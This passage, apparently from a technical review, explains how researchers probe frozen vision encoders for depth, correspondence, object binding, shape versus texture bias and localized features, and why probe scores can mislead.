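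The researchers couldn't isolate why CLIP and SigLIP did poorly on depth. The training data alone can't explain it, because Stable Diffusion learned from the same image collection as one version of CLIP and did well. SigLIP uses a different loss from CLIP and still did poorly. Changing CLIP's architecture from a transformer to a convolutional network, with the same training collection, raised its score in rooms from 52.5% to 78.1%. But among encoders trained to classify images, the transformer did better than the convolutional network. The poor results therefore apply to particular combinations of architecture and training method. They don't show that learning from captions destroys information about depth, or that vision-language models in general don't encode it.

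Encoders that scored well on depth also tended to score well on surface normals, with correlations above 0.82 across the single-image tests. But DINOv2's depth and normal errors on indoor scenes had a correlation of only 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. So a representation with good average scores on both properties may not be reliable about both in the same places.

### Matching points across viewpoints

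To test whether representations stay consistent as the camera moves, El Banani and colleagues trained no probe at all. For each point p in one view, they found the two points in the other view with the most similar features, q₀ and q₁. They then calculated

r = 1 − D(p, q₀) / D(p, q₁),

where D is the cosine distance between two feature vectors, and kept the 1,000 matches with the highest r. Distances of 0.10 and 0.40 give r = 0.75, a distinctive match. Distances of 0.10 and 0.11 give r = 0.09, which is what one might expect for a chair leg that looks like all the others.

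When two views of an object were less than 30 degrees apart, 90.6% of the matches from DINOv2's last layer were correct, but only 32.0% were correct at 90 to 120 degrees. For one layer of Stable Diffusion, the figure fell from 91.2% to 11.1%. The two encoders would have scored about the same in a test with only small camera movements.

When El Banani and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to match parts across different chairs, it confused one leg with another and one seat corner with another. On aeroplanes, it confused the left and right stabilisers but still found the vertical one. The features seem to combine the kind of part with its position in the picture, so matching fails when the objects face different directions.

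*SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this distinction, with labelled points on 100 categories of object. One score counts a match as correct if it lands on the right kind of part, such as any wheel. A stricter score requires the right individual part, such as the front left wheel. In a separate test, the candidates are all parts of the right kind, so the encoder's features only have to pick out the right one, and guessing would succeed 41.2% of the time.

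| Encoder | Right kind of part | Right individual part | Choice among repeated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 71.9% |
| DINOv3 | 69.7% | 55.5% | 76.0% |
| Stable Diffusion | 60.5% | 49.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder | 36.8% | 26.0% | 66.1% |
| CLIP | 25.2% | 16.2% | 64.7% |
| MAE | 14.4% | 9.4% | 66.5% |

DINOv2 is the best at finding parts but worse than DINOv3 and Stable Diffusion at telling repeated parts apart. For ordinary chairs, it found the right kind of part 85.0% of the time but the right individual part only 41.9% of the time. Its score for individual parts was lowest when one object was turned 90 degrees relative to the other, while its score for kinds of part hardly changed with the angle. The larger versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 and the recent C-RADIOv4 still find the right individual part only 61% to 63% of the time, and SigLIP finds it less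 than 10% of the time.

No probe can learn the answer when matching is done without training, but this method can miss information about parts. Cosine similarity uses every coordinate, so that information can be present and still have little effect on which vectors are closest. Dünkel and colleagues trained a linear probe on 100 image pairs to bring out the useful coordinates. DINOv2's score for individual parts rose from 60.4% to 69.8%, and the score for PIXIO, an encoder that learns by reconstructing images, rose from 37.5% to 63.3%. PIXIO's low score without training mostly reflected its cosine similarities, and much less what a linear probe could decode.

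### Geometry shared between views

A depth map is relative to one camera. Placing points from several pictures in one shared space is a harder test because it requires information about how the camera moved. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) took four frames from a video and trained a probe to predict each frame's depth map and camera position, as well as the 3D coordinates of every visible point relative to the first frame.

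The probe is a small four-layer transformer that passes information between frames, so it could work out some of the geometry itself. To measure this, Huang and colleagues also trained it on DINOv2 features, which are computed from each frame separately, so any relation between frames had to come from the probe. On videos of single objects, DINOv2 had slightly lower depth error than V-JEPA, a self-supervised video encoder (0.209 against 0.214), but its error on shared 3D coordinates was 27% higher. On larger scenes, DINOv2 was still ahead on depth, but its coordinate error was 79% higher, a difference that measuring depth alone would have missed.

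The video generator WAN2.1-14B did much better than either. On the larger scenes it also beat Fast3R, a network trained on 3D data that did not include these scenes. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that video models can develop strong 3D representations from ordinary video. The reference geometry came from VGGT, another network that estimates 3D structure, so the errors measure disagreement with VGGT's estimates rather than with physical measurements.

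*Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) also extends the surface-normal test. Its probe must express the normals from all views in one shared coordinate frame, and its features, which are built for multiple views, keep matching errors low even at extreme angles. The probe uses attention to combine the views, so it can learn some of the geometry itself even though the encoder is frozen. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that the probe only reads out geometry already present.

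*DINOv3* (2025) reports that replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 as the image encoder in VGGT, a complete 3D system, raised VGGT's two camera-position scores from 85.3 to 86.3 and from 88.2 to 89.6. Because VGGT is trained on a large set of 3D-annotated data, this is good evidence that DINOv3 is a useful starting point for such a system, but weaker evidence about what a small probe could decode from it.

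### Do two patches belong to the same object?

A person who looks at two overlapping deer sees two separate animals. Cognitive scientists call this grouping of features into objects "binding", and some have doubted that vision transformers can do it. To study the question, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, labelled pairs of image patches. The label, IsSameObject, is 1 if two patches lie on the same object and 0 otherwise. The labels come from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects.

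The simplest pairwise probe adds a weighted sum of each patch token:

p = σ(w·x + w·y + b).

It has no chance of working well, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. Take two patches from a cat, c and c′, and two from a dog, d and d′. Before σ is applied, the scores of the two same-object pairs, (c, c′) and (d, d′), add up to

w·c + w·c′ + w·d + w·d′ + 2b.

The scores of the mixed pairs (c, d) and (c′, d′) have the same sum as the scores of the two same-object pairs, so the probe can't give both same-object pairs a positive score and both mixed pairs a negative one. It can still learn that some kinds of patch, such as sky, usually belong to large objects and so are more likely to be in the same object as another patch.

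Li and colleagues' quadratic probe multiplies the two tokens instead:

p = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b).

The matrix W₁ reduces each token from d numbers to a much smaller number, k. W₂ is the same matrix with the signs of some rows flipped, so that agreement on those coordinates counts against the patches belonging together. Suppose k = 1, b = 0, and the reduction turns every cat patch into 2 and every dog patch into −2. Two cat patches score 4, as do two dog patches, which gives a probability of 0.98 that they belong together. A mixed pair scores −4, which gives a probability of 0.02. Li and colleagues expected the information to take this form because transformers also compare tokens by multiplying them when they compute attention.

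The quadratic probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, at a layer about three quarters of the way through the network. Always answering "different" scores 72.6%, because most pairs lie on different objects, so the probe removed nearly two thirds of that baseline's errors. A threshold on the distance between the two patch embeddings scored 77.16%. The quadratic probe also beat a probe that first assigned each patch to an object class and then compared the classes, which suggests that the representation holds more than class labels.

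### Where is the grouping information, and does it matter?

Li and colleagues made a test image with four identical red cars, aligned so that each was cut into patches the same way. They subtracted the tokens of one car from the matching tokens of the other three. The differences formed three separate clusters, visible in the first three principal components (the directions along which the differences vary most). They concluded that IsSameObject occupies a low-dimensional subspace, meaning that a few directions hold most of it.

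This image alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Three cluster centres always lie in a plane, however many objects the representation could distinguish. The cars differ only in position, so a representation of position could produce the same clusters. Li and colleagues count such differences as part of the binding signal. They also prove that a transformer's attention layer would give two identical patches identical outputs if the patches had the same position code. Position information is therefore necessary for separating identical objects, and this test can't distinguish it from information about which patches belong to the same object.

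To test whether the information used by the probe matters, researchers took the part of each token that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of an image at layer 18. They then retrained simple segmentation heads on the result and measured mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The score fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for outlining individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for labelling regions by class. Shuffling also raised DINO's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675.

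They also did the reverse, using the true outlines to replace each patch's binding component with the average for its object. The score for individual objects rose to 37.0%. The score for classes rose to 44.9% at half strength but was 43.6% at full strength, slightly below its original value. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks. Shuffling may also have moved class or position information to the wrong patches.

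### How distance changes the result

Two patches on the same object are usually close together. A probe can therefore do well on average by linking nearby patches, even if it fails to connect a bus's front bumper with its rear window. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) tested this by measuring how the probe's output for two patches on the same object changes with the distance between the patches.

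In DINOv3, for objects covering at least 64 patches, the average probability of "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 apart. The curves for smaller objects were very similar wherever they could be compared, so distance explains most of the apparent effect of size. Singal fits the decline with

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the floor that it approaches. On COCO, another collection of outlined photographs, DINOv3 gave λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43. Every additional 5.5 patches therefore cuts the part above the floor to about 37% of its previous size.

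The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, but its size varied. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs was 0.19 with one probe and 0.44 with another. The evidence for a decline is therefore solid, but any particular "range" for binding depends on the probe. Singal also points out that some decline is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches have similar features.

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. Take 1,000 pairs with ADE20K's proportions, 726 on different objects and 274 on the same one, and say that 200 of the same-object pairs are near and 74 are far. Two probes could then produce these results:

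| Pairs | Number | Correct, probe A | Correct, probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 726 | 690 | 690 |
| Same object, near | 200 | 190 | 155 |
| Same object, far | 74 | 22 | 57 |
| All | 1,000 | 902 | 902 |

Probes A and B both have an accuracy of 90.2%, the same as Li and colleagues' best result. Probe A gets 95% of the near pairs right but only 30% of the far ones, while probe B gets about 77% of each. Only probe B's results are evidence that the representation groups the patches of large objects together. Singal's own figures look more like probe A's, with accuracy on same-object pairs of 97.5% for objects of two to four patches and 61.6% for the largest objects.

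### Object or class?

A representation of class alone could produce this floor even if distant parts of an object weren't connected, because two patches on the same dog share the class "dog" at any distance. To separate the effect of class from that of belonging to the same object, Singal looked at pairs of patches on different objects. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at rejecting pairs from two objects of the same class than pairs from objects of different classes. The gap remained after matching for distance and object size. A classifier based on cosine similarity had a gap of 4.8 to 6.0 points, so general similarity between features explains less than half of the probe's gap.

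This is good evidence that the probe partly detects class, but it is less clear how much of the 0.43 floor this explains. The floor is hard to interpret without the probe's scores for equally distant patches on different objects, and Singal's tables of the decline cover only pairs on the same object.

The amount of grouping information also depends on how the encoder was trained. In Li and colleagues' comparison of large transformers, an encoder trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2% and CLIP 82.9%, while MAE reached 76.3%, less than four points above always giving the same answer. Singal found an AUC of 0.85 for CLIP and 0.54 for MAE, which is close to guessing. He found no measurable decline with distance in MAE because there was hardly any signal to begin with. He tested one layer and one probe per model, but both studies indicate that the architecture alone does not produce grouping.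 CLIP's comparison with DINOv2 is less secure because Li and colleagues had to feed CLIP each picture as several separate crops, so many pairs of patches had never been processed together.

The studies disagree about what happens in later layers. In a test image with two identical red cars and a third of a different brand, Li and colleagues found that DINOv2's middle layers distinguished individual cars, while its later layers represented all the red cars increasingly alike. Linear probes for patch coordinates also became less accurate near the end, at layer 21. They concluded that the network uses position to separate objects, then discards it in favour of class. Singal found nearly the opposite across ADE20K. In DINOv2, the same-class gap was largest in the middle of the network, at 13.5 points, and smallest at the end, at 4.0, while the floor fell from 0.53 to almost zero.

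Singal measured only four layers per model, and Li and colleagues' evidence for merging comes from test images with a few red cars. Real objects of the same class often differ in colour, shape and lighting, so a late layer has more ways to separate them than it does with the red cars. Testing whether this explains the disagreement would require varying class, appearance and distance independently, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs.

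## How do purpose-made images test for a property?

An experimenter who draws or renders the images can change one property and hold the others fixed, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs. The experimenter may then only need to measure how much the representation changes when the property changes, without training a probe.

### A similarity test, step by step

A curved edge looks curved from almost any viewpoint, but how strongly it appears to curve depends on where the viewer stands. Psychologists therefore call the difference between straight and curved a non-accidental property, and the degree of curvature a metric one. People are more sensitive to non-accidental changes. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *MindSet*, provide images for testing whether the same is true of an encoder. The test has five steps:

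1. Take a base image of a simple solid with slightly curved sides.
2. Make a variant that changes the property, with straight sides.
3. Make a matched variant that keeps the property, with sides that curve more strongly.
4. Run all three images through the frozen encoder and record their representations at one layer.
5. Measure how far each variant lies from the base, and compare the two distances.

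Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per image:

| Image | Representation | Cosine similarity to base | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, slightly curved | (4, 3) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Strongly curved | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Straight | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

All three vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 25. For the base and the straight solid, that is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 25 = 0.60. The straight solid is ten times as far from the base as the strongly curved one, which is the human-like result. One set of three images is weak evidence, so the experimenter repeats the test with many solids.

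The choice of distance can change the answer. A variant at (8, 6) would have a cosine distance of zero from the base, because cosine distance ignores length, but its straight-line distance would be 5.

Matching the two variants is just as important. If straightening the sides alters more pixels than bending them further, a representation that only copied the pixels would pass the test. Running the same comparison on the raw pixels would reveal this problem. A representation could also pass by relying on shading, so Biscione and colleagues supply shaded, outlined and silhouette versions of the solids.

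### Thirty experiments from psychology

The solids belong to MindSet: Vision, a toolbox of image sets based on 30 psychological findings. Biscione and colleagues built it because most comparisons between networks and human vision use unmanipulated images. Texture and shape are correlated in such images, so a network that classifies by texture can still predict the activity of a brain that responds to shape.

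One image set starts with two images that each contain one dot, in different places. The experimenter then adds a second dot to both images, in the same place. The new dot can't distinguish the images by itself, but the resulting pair of dots has a different slant or spacing in each image. If the two representations move further apart, the encoder must be sensitive to how the dots are arranged. In earlier experiments, networks showed some of this sensitivity, but only in their later layers, whereas people are thought to register such arrangements early in visual processing.

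The toolbox supports three kinds of test. Similarity tests work as described above. Classification tests present an ordinary image classifier with line drawings or silhouettes of familiar objects. Decoder tests train a small probe on a frozen network, and the probe's errors can be evidence of what the network represents. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer when the fins at its ends point outward than when they point inward. The experimenter trains a probe to predict the line's length from images in which the fins lie scattered away from the line, then tests it on the illusion. If the representation is human-like, the probe should overestimate the length of lines with outward fins and underestimate the length of lines with inward fins.

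Biscione and colleagues ran nine of the experiments on 15 networks. The networks were more sensitive to non-accidental changes than to metric ones. They also represented a partly hidden square as more like a whole square than a square with a matching notch cut out of it. But most showed no Müller-Lyer illusion, and they lacked the human sensitivity to how an object's parts relate to one another. People recognised over 90% of the altered objects in the classification tests, and the networks recognised far fewer.

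The successes are less certain than the failures because the main results use whichever layer of each network showed the largest difference between conditions, and one layer among many can show a large difference by chance. Biscione and colleagues acknowledge that results varied considerably across layers and that some human-like patterns did not hold under closer analysis.

Others have since used the toolbox. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) adds 22 tests generated with it to a set of clinical vision tests.

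### Stripes, flashes and moving dots

Purpose-made images can also supply the training data for an ordinary linear probe. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way to study models of the mouse's primary visual cortex. These models, known as digital twins, learn to predict how individual neurons respond to what the animal sees. All eight models learned from the same recordings of three mice running freely in an arena, and differed only in their visual encoder, which reduces each video frame to 108 numbers. A recurrent stage then combines the frames over time.

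The researchers froze each model and trained probes for three properties:

- Orientation: which of eight ranges of angle does a striped pattern fall in? Guessing gives 0.125.
- Contrast: did a small striped patch flash against a noisy background? The score averages accuracy over patches from invisible to full contrast.
- Motion: which of two directions do the dots in a clip move in? Some dots move together and the rest move randomly. The score averages accuracy over clips with different shares of dots moving together, and guessing gives 0.5.

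Lima and colleagues let some other properties vary at random. In the orientation task, for example, the stripes varied in spacing, contrast, blur and noise. Because the variation was random, none of these properties could predict the label, just as if they had been fixed. The researchers also tested the orientation probes on stripes with shifted values of blur, noise and spacing.

| Encoder | Neural prediction (correlation) | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
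|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| Original CNN | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
| ResNet | 0.484 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.515 |
| EfficientNet | 0.466 | 0.548 | 0.880 | 0.514 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.704 | 0.510 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| MobileNet | 0.473 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.505 |

SqueezeNet and the original CNN have almost the same contrast score, but their orientation scores differ by 0.16. Prediction accuracy alone would not reveal this difference, because the two models predict the neurons about equally well.

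Five of the eight encoders stayed close to chance on motion, and even the best score, 0.562, is modest. It would mean about 62% accuracy on the easiest clips if accuracy rose linearly from 50% on clips where no dots moved together. The encoder processes each frame separately, so the recurrent stage has to recover the direction by comparing 108-number summaries, and the probe receives only its state after the last five of 80 frames. The scores therefore measure the motion information that this readout makes available from unfamiliar dot patterns.

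The table also lacks an untrained model, so the orientation scores alone don't show that learning to predict neurons produced this information.

### Fixing the observer instead of fitting it

Researchers often probe an encoder repeatedly during training to find out when a property becomes decodable, and they fit a new probe each time. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk propose keeping the probe fixed. They draw a random direction a once, before looking at any labels, and compute

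q(x) = a·h(x),

where h(x) is the representation of image x. The direction never changes, so any change in how q relates to the property must come from the representation. They call this a passive probe.

They used 256 passive probes on each of five training runs in three tasks. They tracked how large the finished network's error would be on each example, which is not a visual property such as texture or depth. For an image classifier, ordinary linear probes explained 0.5% of the variation in this error before training and 19% afterwards. The passive probes explained almost none of it at either point, although the classifier's accuracy had risen from 1% to 71%. For a network that filled in missing parts of images, the share explained rose from 6% to 20% with ordinary linear probes and from 0.1% to 0.5% with passive ones.

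The passive scores are tiny because the classifier's representation has 192 coordinates. If these varied equally and independently, even a property that a linear probe could predict perfectly would have an average squared correlation of only 1/192, or about 0.005, with a random direction. A low passive score is therefore no evidence that a property is missing. The method is better suited to tracking change, and how well it works for visual properties is not yet known.

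A stricter version removes from both the random direction and the representation everything the network's final layer uses. In the filling-in task, the explained variation still rose from 0.1% to 1.0%. Information about the coming error had therefore built up in a part of the representation that does not affect the network's output.

### Texture or shape?

The best-known purpose-made images in this field show a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such cue-conflict images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures from the same 16 categories, using only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Then they counted how often people and networks chose the category of the shape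 or that of the texture:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a convolutional network (CNN), had 22.1%, and the other three CNNs ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%, presumably because texture no longer predicted the category.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined the representation behind such answers by training probes on frozen layers to predict the shape and texture categories of the same kind of image. Their ResNet-50 answered with the shape category for only 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Yet probes on the layer just before the final averaging decoded shape with 66.2% accuracy and texture with 80.9%. In AlexNet,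 an older network, shape was easier to decode than texture (77.9% against 65.6%), although its answers still favoured texture.

An invented network shows how both results can be true. Its representation has two numbers. The first, s, is +1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's. The second, t, is +1 for a cat's fur and −1 for an elephant's skin. The final layer computes s + 4t and answers "cat" if the result is positive. An ordinary cat scores +5 and an ordinary elephant −5, so the network classifies every ordinary photograph correctly. A cat with elephant skin scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the network answers "elephant". The network's shape bias is 0%, even though a probe that reads s decodes shape perfectly.

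The network also uses shape, because s contributes to every score. Cue-conflict images show which cue determines the network's answer when the two disagree, but the other cue may still affect the scores.

Hermann and colleagues trained the probes on repainted images, whereas the network's final layer had been trained only on photographs. This advantage may account for part of the gap in ResNet-50.

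Their other experiments suggest that the preference for texture comes mostly from training. Networks trained on images of large letters made of small letters learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. In ordinary ImageNet training, replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Shape bias reached 62.2% with added blur, noise and colour distortion, a larger minimum crop size and longer training, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

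Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Shape or Texture* that most shape information appears in the first few rounds of training and sits largely in the network's last few layers. Hermann and colleagues found that shape becomes harder to decode towards the output. The findings are compatible if the late convolutional layers hold much of the shape information and the final steps discard some of it.

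### Where the dispute stands

Recent criticism concerns the images themselves. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. People in the original study answered by clicking on category icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. In the standard images, the texture also covers the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that simply removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did. The score therefore depends heavily on how much of the picture the texture covers, which makes it a poor measure of a network's general preference.

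The ratio also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, presents each cue separately, in 6,000 images from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as brain coral. It scores each image as 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct category among all the network's predictions, and averages the scores. A correct category in second place scores 0.5.

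On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 on these images and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognises each cue by itself, without forcing a choice between them, so the lower figure doesn't refute the higher one. The 0.49 figure also depends on which categories the researchers picked, because hourglass shapes, for example, might be easier or harder to recognise than coral textures.

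The original observation that standard ImageNet CNNs usually follow the texture in these particular images has held up. The broader claim that they recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture is now in serious doubt, and their answers alone never justified the claim that their representations do not encode shape. Researchers still use the old score, however. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses it to evaluate a new training method.

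### What control costs

Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain little or no texture, and the networks did much worse on them than people did. But the networks had learned from photographs, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors even if the representation encoded shape well. Researchers turned to style transfer because repainted photographs look more natural, although they mix shape and texture cues. REFINED-BIAS uses separate cues again and, to reduce the effect of the unfamiliar style, chooses categories that networks can still recognise. ImageNet-trained CNNs, on average, ranked the right category first for 46% of its shape images and 63% of its texture images. The results may not carry over to categories that are harder to recognise from one cue.

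A failure on artificial images is ambiguous unless the encoder succeeds on an easy task with images in the same style. If an encoder represents all white line drawings almost identically, its failure to detect one altered line is weak evidence about its sensitivity to shape in photographs.

Success on clean images also has limits, because little varies in them apart from the property itself (they have an unusually low nuisance-to-signal ratio). A direction that separates straight solids from curved ones on a blank background may be useless in a cluttered kitchen. A probe trained on artificial images should therefore also be tested on real ones, as Theodoridis and colleagues' pedestrian probes were. The images in a similarity test can be made more like photographs in stages, by adding shading, texture and then a background to the same matched solids. The stage at which the difference between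 the two distances disappears would show how much clutter it takes to remove the encoder's sensitivity to the property.

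## Does a low probe score mean the property is missing?

If a probe does no better than guessing, the representation may not encode the property. But the property may be there in a form that no weighted sum can detect. The readout may have removed it by averaging, another layer may hold it, or the probe may have had too few training images.

A low probe score can come from a representation failure or a readout failure. In a representation failure, the patch tokens don't contain the property. In a readout failure, the patch tokens contain it, but the single vector that reaches the probe doesn't make it available. The score alone isn't enough to determine which failure occurred.

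### A code that no weighted sum can read

Imagine pictures of two balls, each red or blue. The representation has one number per ball, +1 for red and −1 for blue. The property to decode is whether the balls have the same colour. This is a version of XOR ("exclusive or"), the standard example of a problem that linear classifiers cannot solve.

| Left ball | Right ball | Representation (u, v) | Same colour? | Linear score u + v − 1 | Product u × v |
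|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | (1, 1) | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Red | Blue | (1, −1) | No | −1 | −1 |
| Blue | Red | (−1, 1) | No | −1 | −1 |
| Blue | Blue | (−1, −1) | Yes | −3 | +1 |

A positive score means "same colour", so this linear probe gets three pictures right and fails on the one with two blue balls. No other weights do better, because the scores of the two same-colour pictures always add up to the same total as the scores of the two different-colour pictures. The first two scores therefore can't both be positive while the other two are both negative. The additive probe for object grouping failed for the same reason.

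A probe trained in the ordinary way wouldn't even get three of the four pictures right. When the four pictures are equally common, the cross-entropy loss is lowest with both weights and the constant offset at zero, so the probe outputs a probability of 0.5 for every picture. The two numbers still determine the answer completely, and a probe that receives their product gets all four pictures right.

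The usual check is to train a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a hidden layer, as well as a linear probe. If the MLP scores higher, that suggests the property is encoded nonlinearly, although a larger probe can also compute more of the answer itself. The MLP often scores no higher. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests both probes on encoders for recordings of brain activity, the MLP's average score was higher in only two of 18 comparisons, and in one it was 0.132 lower.

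### Too few training images

How the representation encodes the property can't explain that drop, because an MLP can closely imitate any linear probe. The best MLP is therefore at least about as good as the best linear probe, but training may not find that MLP, especially with little data.

Linear probes need enough data too. Take an invented representation with d = 1,152 coordinates. Striped images are centred on a point μ and plain ones on −μ, with independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. If μ has length 2, the best possible linear probe is right 97.7% of the time. A simple linear probe that has to estimate μ from n training images reaches roughly

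accuracy ≈ Φ( ||μ||² / √(||μ||² + d/n) ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The term d/n is the estimation error added up over all the coordinates. With 20 training images the accuracy is about 69%, with 100 it is 85%, and with 1,000 it is 96%. The representation is the same each time.

Researchers can check for this problem by training the probe on increasingly large subsets of the images. If the held-out score is still rising when the probe is trained on all of them, that score underestimates what the probe could decode with more images.

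### How averaging hides a small object

Suppose an edit to an image changes M of its N patch tokens and leaves the others alone. If the changed tokens move by Δx̄ on average, the mean of all the tokens moves by

Δz = (M/N) Δx̄.

One version of the SigLIP encoder cuts a 384-pixel image into 27 × 27 = 729 patches. An object 28 pixels wide touches at most nine of them, so M/N is at most 9/729, or 1/81. If recolouring the object moves each of its nine tokens by 8.1 units, the average moves by only 0.1. (This is an approximation, because a transformer's attention layers also spread some of the change to other patches.)

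A probe could make up for the shrinking alone by using weights 81 times as large, but those weights would also magnify every change in the other 720 patches. The probe's success therefore depends on how large the relevant change is compared with the irrelevant ones.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, measure this with a nuisance-to-signal ratio, or NSR. They first rescale every coordinate of the readout vector to have the same spread over the training images. They then calculate

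NSR = V / (S + ε).

S, the signal, is the average squared change per coordinate when an edit to the target object changes the correct label. V, the nuisance, is the average variance per coordinate among images that have the same target but different surroundings. The nuisance-to-signal ratio (NSR) divides V by S, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. If a typical coordinate moves by 0.2 when the label changes and has a variance of 0.4 when only the surroundings change, the NSR is 0.4 / 0.04 = 10. A readout that isolates the target might move by 1 and have a variance of 0.3, which gives an NSR of 0.3.

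A high NSR is a sign that a probe may fail, but it doesn't prove that it will. If one coordinate out of 1,152 tracked the target perfectly and the rest tracked the surroundings, the NSR would be very high, but a linear probe could still be right every time. It's best to read the ratio together with the probe's accuracy.

### The foveated probe

Michalkiewicz and colleagues kept SigLIP frozen and changed only the readout. They compared four:

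- The average readout gives every patch token the same weight.
- The summary readout is the single vector that SigLIP learned to produce for matching images with captions.
- The foveated readout, named after the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, is a weighted average. Training learns one query vector q, and patches whose tokens match q get more weight.
- The oracle readout averages only the patches that overlap the target, using its known location.

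In symbols, the foveated readout is

z = Σ αᵢ xᵢ, with α = softmax(x̂ᵢ·q) up to a scale factor,

where x̂ᵢ is a normalised copy of patch token xᵢ and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. If 90% of the weight falls on the target's patches, the recolouring in the example above moves z by about 7.3 units instead of 0.1. Each readout feeds its own small MLP probe. Training adjusts q and the probe together from the labels alone, with no information about where the target is.

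The main task uses images with a white background, one target and 10 to 50 distractors. The target is a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, which makes six classes. Some distractors are lures that share the target's colour or shape, but only the target combines one of the three colours with one of the two shapes. The probes trained on 6,000 such images.

For the test, the researchers made pairs of images by swapping the target's colour or shape with that of another object. The swap changes the correct label but not the number of objects of each colour or shape. A pair counts as correct only if the probe gets both images right, so guessing succeeds 1/36 of the time, or 2.8%.

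| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape only | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 3.2% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| Average | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Foveated | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
| Oracle | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| Guessing | 2.8% | 25% | 1% |

The oracle's 99.3% on the main task shows that the target's own patch tokens contain its colour and shape in an easily decodable form. The two global readouts (summary and average) therefore failed to capture information that was present in the patch tokens. Linear probes gave the same pattern, so a nonlinear code doesn't explain the failure. The pattern also held for two other encoders, CLIP and SigLIP 2.

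The global probes still did better than chance, which was 16.7%. On single images with 10 to 19 distractors, the average readout was 65.7% accurate. With 40 or more distractors, its accuracy fell to 44.8% and its NSR rose from 7.0 to 15.4. The foveated readout's accuracy stayed at 96% or above, with an NSR of about 0.3.

The global probes seem to have estimated how much of each colour and shape the whole scene contained. The average readout was right 38.2% of the time with one lure of the target's shape in the scene and 66.6% of the time with three, while extra lures of the other target shape lowered its accuracy. A probe that relies on these totals gives the same answer before and after a swap that preserves them, so it must be wrong for one image in the pair.

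The swaps also make averaging look worse than dilution alone would. When the target turns from red to yellow, another object turns from yellow to red, and the two changes partly cancel in the average. The shape-only task avoids this because all its objects are black and the edit only turns a circle into a triangle, or the reverse. On this task, the average readout classified 58.9% of pairs correctly, well above guessing but 35 points below the foveated readout. That gap is the better estimate of how much dilution lowers accuracy, although this task also has a smaller target and some much larger distractors.

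### The same test on photographs

The third task uses photographs with two objects of the same kind in different colours. One pair of questions asks for the colour of the "above animal" (brown) and the "below animal" (white). The foveated readout now computes its query from the question, so the two questions can select different patches.

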